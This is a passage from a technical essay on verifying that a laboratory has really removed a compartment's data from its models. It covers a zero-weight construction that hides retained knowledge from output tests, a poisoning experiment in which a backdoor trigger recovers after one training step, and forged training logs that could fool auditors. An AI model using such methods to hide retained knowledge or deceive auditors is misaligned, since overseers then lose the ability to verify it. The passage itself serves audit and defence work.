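The key service's log can also narrow the search for decrypted copies. Suppose it lists 40 releases of C's data key in six months: 37 to servers that the laboratory has since shut down, two to merging jobs and one to an engineer's workstation. If the servers could not pass the decrypted file on, the laboratory only has to investigate the two merging jobs and the workstation. It would have no such list if it had stored the adapter as an ordinary shared file.

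### Why output tests cannot prove removal

An auditor might prefer to ask the remaining system about C's method and see whether it knows the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that no test of this kind can show that the knowledge is gone. Let f be the original model and g any model that passes the tests. Someone can put f's hidden layer, h_f, beside g's hidden layer, h_g, and connect it to the output with zero weights:

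output = W_g · h_g + 0 · h_f

The combined model gives the same outputs as g for every input, so any accuracy score, membership inference attack or comparison with a retrained model's answers gives the same result for both. But f's hidden layer is still in the file, and anyone with the file can reconnect it. In the toy model, where the base is 10 and C's agents answer 16, this corresponds to computing 1 × 10 + 0 × 16, which equals 10 but still contains the 16.

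If an administrator just sets the scaling factor on the adapter's correction to zero instead of deleting the file, the system answers exactly like the base model, so no number of questions would reveal whether the file was deleted.

Ordinary unlearning can produce similar results without any deception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 methods of making a small image classifier forget the digit 3. After almost every method, the classifier recognised at most 0.6% of the 3s. One method deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged.

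They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden layers. A probe can pick out 3s to some extent even in a model retrained without any, because a 3 resembles other digits, so they compared each method with five retrained models. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained models on every probe. Some left too much information about the digit, and others removed more than retraining would, which can itself show that someone tampered with the model.

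#### A backdoor that came back

A second experiment used backdoors. An attacker adds images with a hidden trigger and a wrong label to the training data, and the model trained on them gives the wrong label whenever an image contains the trigger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of a standard image dataset, using three kinds of trigger, and assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of the poisoned images.

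After retraining without those images, the attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the model still learned the trigger from the other poisoned images. Editing a single layer lowered the success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the edited model's outputs looked almost like those of a clean model.

The trigger was still in the earlier layers. After an edit to the last layer, one training step brought the attack back to 97%, 100% and 76% for the three triggers. Across the edits tested, restoring the attack took between one and ten steps.

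Those steps included a few poisoned images, so the model was partly relearning the trigger. But a clean model given the same training stayed at 1% to 2%, so most of the recovery must have come from what the edited model already contained. The study tested no language models, but its result is consistent with the attacks on models that had unlearned fictitious authors. Those models also retained knowledge despite near-perfect scores on the standard test.

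### Why the final weights are not proof either

An auditor can inspect the weights but can't determine from them which data the model was trained on. In the toy model, a base trained on 8, 12 and C's document, 16, equals 12, and so does a base trained on 11 and 13. An auditor who sees 12 therefore can't tell whether C's document was in the training data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that real training has the same ambiguity. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, so a batch without the deleted example produces almost the same step as a batch with it if their average gradients are almost the same.

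They then considered a laboratory that offers its training log as proof. The log lists the weights w_t before each step and the batch x_t used in it. An auditor repeats each step, written as g, and accepts the log if

distance between w_{t+1} and g(w_t, x_t) ≤ ε

at every step. The tolerance ε allows for small rounding differences between computers.

A dishonest laboratory can keep its model and alter the training log. For each step that used the deleted example, it draws many random batches from the remaining data and substitutes the one whose update is closest to the original. It already has the weights for every other step, so it doesn't need to forge those. Larger batches make a close match easier to find because their average gradients vary less. Making a batch 100 times larger typically cuts that variation to a tenth.

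On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000 images. Even when the forgers drew on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 0.0001. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make auditable claims only about the procedure it used, and only if outsiders can check that procedure. The same applies to certified unlearning, because a proof about an algorithm is useful only if the developer ran that algorithm.

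Later work suggests that these forgeries are easier to catch than the argument implies. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the forgeries' errors are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest reruns. It also describes work by Baluta and colleagues, who argue that auditors should accept no error and prove that existing forging methods can't reach zero error. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless the data have been engineered for the purpose.

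An auditor should therefore require a byte-for-byte match wherever the hardware and software allow it. This defeats the known attacks on training logs, but the final weights alone are still not sufficient evidence.

### What output tests can catch

A test can prove that removal failed even if it can't prove that removal succeeded. If the base model outputs a detail found only in C's documents, the laboratory has missed something, either in the weights or in the files the model can read.

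The laboratory can prepare for this by planting canaries (invented phrases that occur nowhere else) in C's documents before training. If a remaining model completes one, the phrase almost certainly came from C. Failure to complete any is weaker evidence that the model retains nothing from C, especially for distilled models, which seldom pick up such strings.

When a test finds no leaks, the auditor can put an upper limit on the leak rate. If 300 randomly chosen questions of one kind produce no leak, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate for that kind is below 1%. This limit doesn't cover cleverer kinds of questions or an attacker who can change the weights.

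A correct removal can also fail output tests. X's checks include a membership inference attack, which should score near 0.5, the result of guessing. In a trial, a model retrained without the deleted examples scored 0.411, outside the acceptable range, so a strict auditor would have rejected it even though such retraining defines exact removal. Where possible, thresholds should be based on retrained or otherwise comparable models rather than a fixed number.

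### Evidence about the procedure

#### An unchanged base

The most useful evidence for adapter deletion, and the easiest to produce, is the cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the base file. If the laboratory gave the auditor this hash before anyone wrote C's first document, and the current base file still matches it, the base can't contain anything from C's documents.

This argument holds despite Proposition 2 and the possibility of forged training logs, because the fingerprint covers every weight, including any with no effect on the outputs, and the dates make the base's training log unnecessary. The auditor doesn't need to see C's documents or know how the model works. But the laboratory has to hand over the fingerprint at the time, because one it produces years later with an old date on it proves much less.

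If C's early notes are older than the base, a matching fingerprint shows only that the base hasn't changed since it was fingerprinted, so the laboratory also needs evidence about the base's training data.

#### Lineage records and signed manifests

A lineage record lists what went into each file. For A's adapter, it would give the fingerprints of the base model, every training document and the training program, along with the seed and settings. If an agent wrote any of the documents, the record should also name that agent and the adapter it was using, so that work by C's agents is easy to identify.

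X adds a signed manifest that records, for each deletion, the request, the near-copies that the search found, the method used, the fingerprints of the files and the test results. Entries can only be added, so nobody can quietly replace an old one. If the laboratory regularly sends the auditor a fingerprint of the whole manifest, the auditor can detect later changes.

A signature shows who made an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have been mistaken or lying. The manifest also omits any merged copy that an engineer made without recording it. The manifest works best when the systems write its entries automatically and the key service releases an adapter only to jobs on record.

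#### Repeating the training

An auditor can independently check a replay, which repeats the training without the deleted examples. In X's design, the training program writes a 32-byte record for each small batch, containing the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and a fingerprint of the list of examples. A separate, restricted file links those fingerprints to the examples. The log for 800,000 batches takes up 25.6 megabytes.

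To get identical bytes, the developer has to start from a checkpoint that none of the deleted examples influenced. The program has to add up the errors in a batch instead of averaging them, because with an average, removing an example changes the weight of the rest. The remaining examples must receive the same random numbers as before. The hardware, drivers and software versions must also match, and the system does not run if any of them has changed.

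In X's small controlled run, the weights and optimizer state matched full retraining byte for byte, but the replay covered only two training steps. In another trial, the checkpoint already contained some influence from the deleted examples, and the result differed from retraining, as expected. X has not shown that the method works across many graphics processors, or built the complete system that would choose between replay and the other removal methods. The guarantee also doesn't cover models compressed afterwards.

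Replaying an adapter's training is much easier than replaying a base model's. As a rule of thumb, full training takes six operations per weight for each token, and LoRA takes about two thirds of that. If A's documents contain 10 million tokens and the base has 8 billion weights, one pass of LoRA training takes about 3.2 × 10^17 operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about 13 minutes. Training the base on 15 trillion tokens would take the same chip about 57 years.

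The auditor can therefore repeat all of A's training but only parts of the base's. Suppose the laboratory saved 1,000 checkpoints of the base and forged the log in three of the segments between them. An auditor who repeats 50 randomly chosen segments has only a 14% chance of picking a forged one. Even that check would take almost three years on one chip.

#### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

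Repeating A's training requires A's documents, which the laboratory may not want to show to an outsider. An alternative is hardware attestation. Some processors contain a secret signing key and can sign a statement that a program with a certain fingerprint read certain files and produced a certain result. The auditor can check the signature without seeing the files.

This adds little computing compared with repeating the training, but the laboratory needs suitable hardware and must switch the feature on before training. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The statement covers only that job, so the auditor can't tell from it whether one of the input files contained C's method in different words, or whether the laboratory trained another model on a different machine.

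A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed the stated rules, without revealing the data or weights, so there is no need to trust the chip. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning. It treats forging as a game that the developer wins by finding a batch of retained data whose gradient is close to that of a batch containing deleted data. It also proposes defences against two published forging attacks.

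Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training it covers. For its adapters, the laboratory would use less computing if it cleared an auditor for A and B and let them repeat the training. Proofs make more sense for small computations whose inputs no outsider may see.

### The audit of compartment C

Some of the checks must come before the deletion because they need the material that will be destroyed. The laboratory first stops C's agents and blocks new releases of the key. While it can still open the adapter, it compares the adapter with every model file to find merged copies, and uses the saved answers to test suspected student models. It then deletes what it found, shuts down the servers and destroys the key in front of the auditor. Finally, it retrains A's adapter without the report from C's agent, and the auditor repeats that training.

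The auditor also needs a few questions about C's method to test the remaining models. The laboratory should encrypt these questions under a separate key and destroy that key after the tests.

For the adapter deletion, the audit looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory destroyed C's adapter file | Backups that opened before the key's destruction and fail to open now | The key service, or a restored backup of it, opens one |
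| No readable copy remains | The log of key releases, with an explanation of what happened to each decrypted copy | A copy on a laptop, in a crash report or in an old checkpoint |
| The base contains nothing from C | A matching fingerprint that the auditor received before C's first document existed | A different fingerprint, or notes on C's method that are older than the base |
| A's and B's adapters do not depend on C | Lineage records, and repeated training that gives the same bytes | A document or setting that came from C, or different bytes on the same hardware and software |
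| No merged model, student or saved output remains | Lineage records, session records and a comparison of every model file with the base | An unlisted file that contains C's method, or a model that completes one of C's canaries |

If C's early notes went into the base's training data, the laboratory has to rely on approximate unlearning for that model. The auditor can then check whether the laboratory followed its procedure and how well the result resists particular attacks:

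| Claim | Evidence | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory applied the stated method to all the notes it found | The signed manifest, and repeated unlearning steps that give the same bytes | Different bytes on the same hardware and software, or a listed note that the laboratory left out |
| It found every copy of the notes | Records of searches for copies and paraphrases | Another copy in the base's training data |
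| Users cannot extract the notes with questions | Hostile prompts, also tried on a comparable model that never saw the notes | An answer containing details found only in the notes |
| The notes do not return after further training or compression | Relearning tests with a control model, and repeated tests on the compressed version | Faster relearning than the control, or a leak after compression |
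| No copy of the old base remains | Destruction of its keys, and a search for unencrypted copies | A backup of the old base, or an unlearning adapter that someone can detach |
| The weights contain nothing from the notes | Only retraining without the notes would establish this; a certificate with a small ε would limit what remains | A failure in any of the tests above, though passing them all would not prove the claim |
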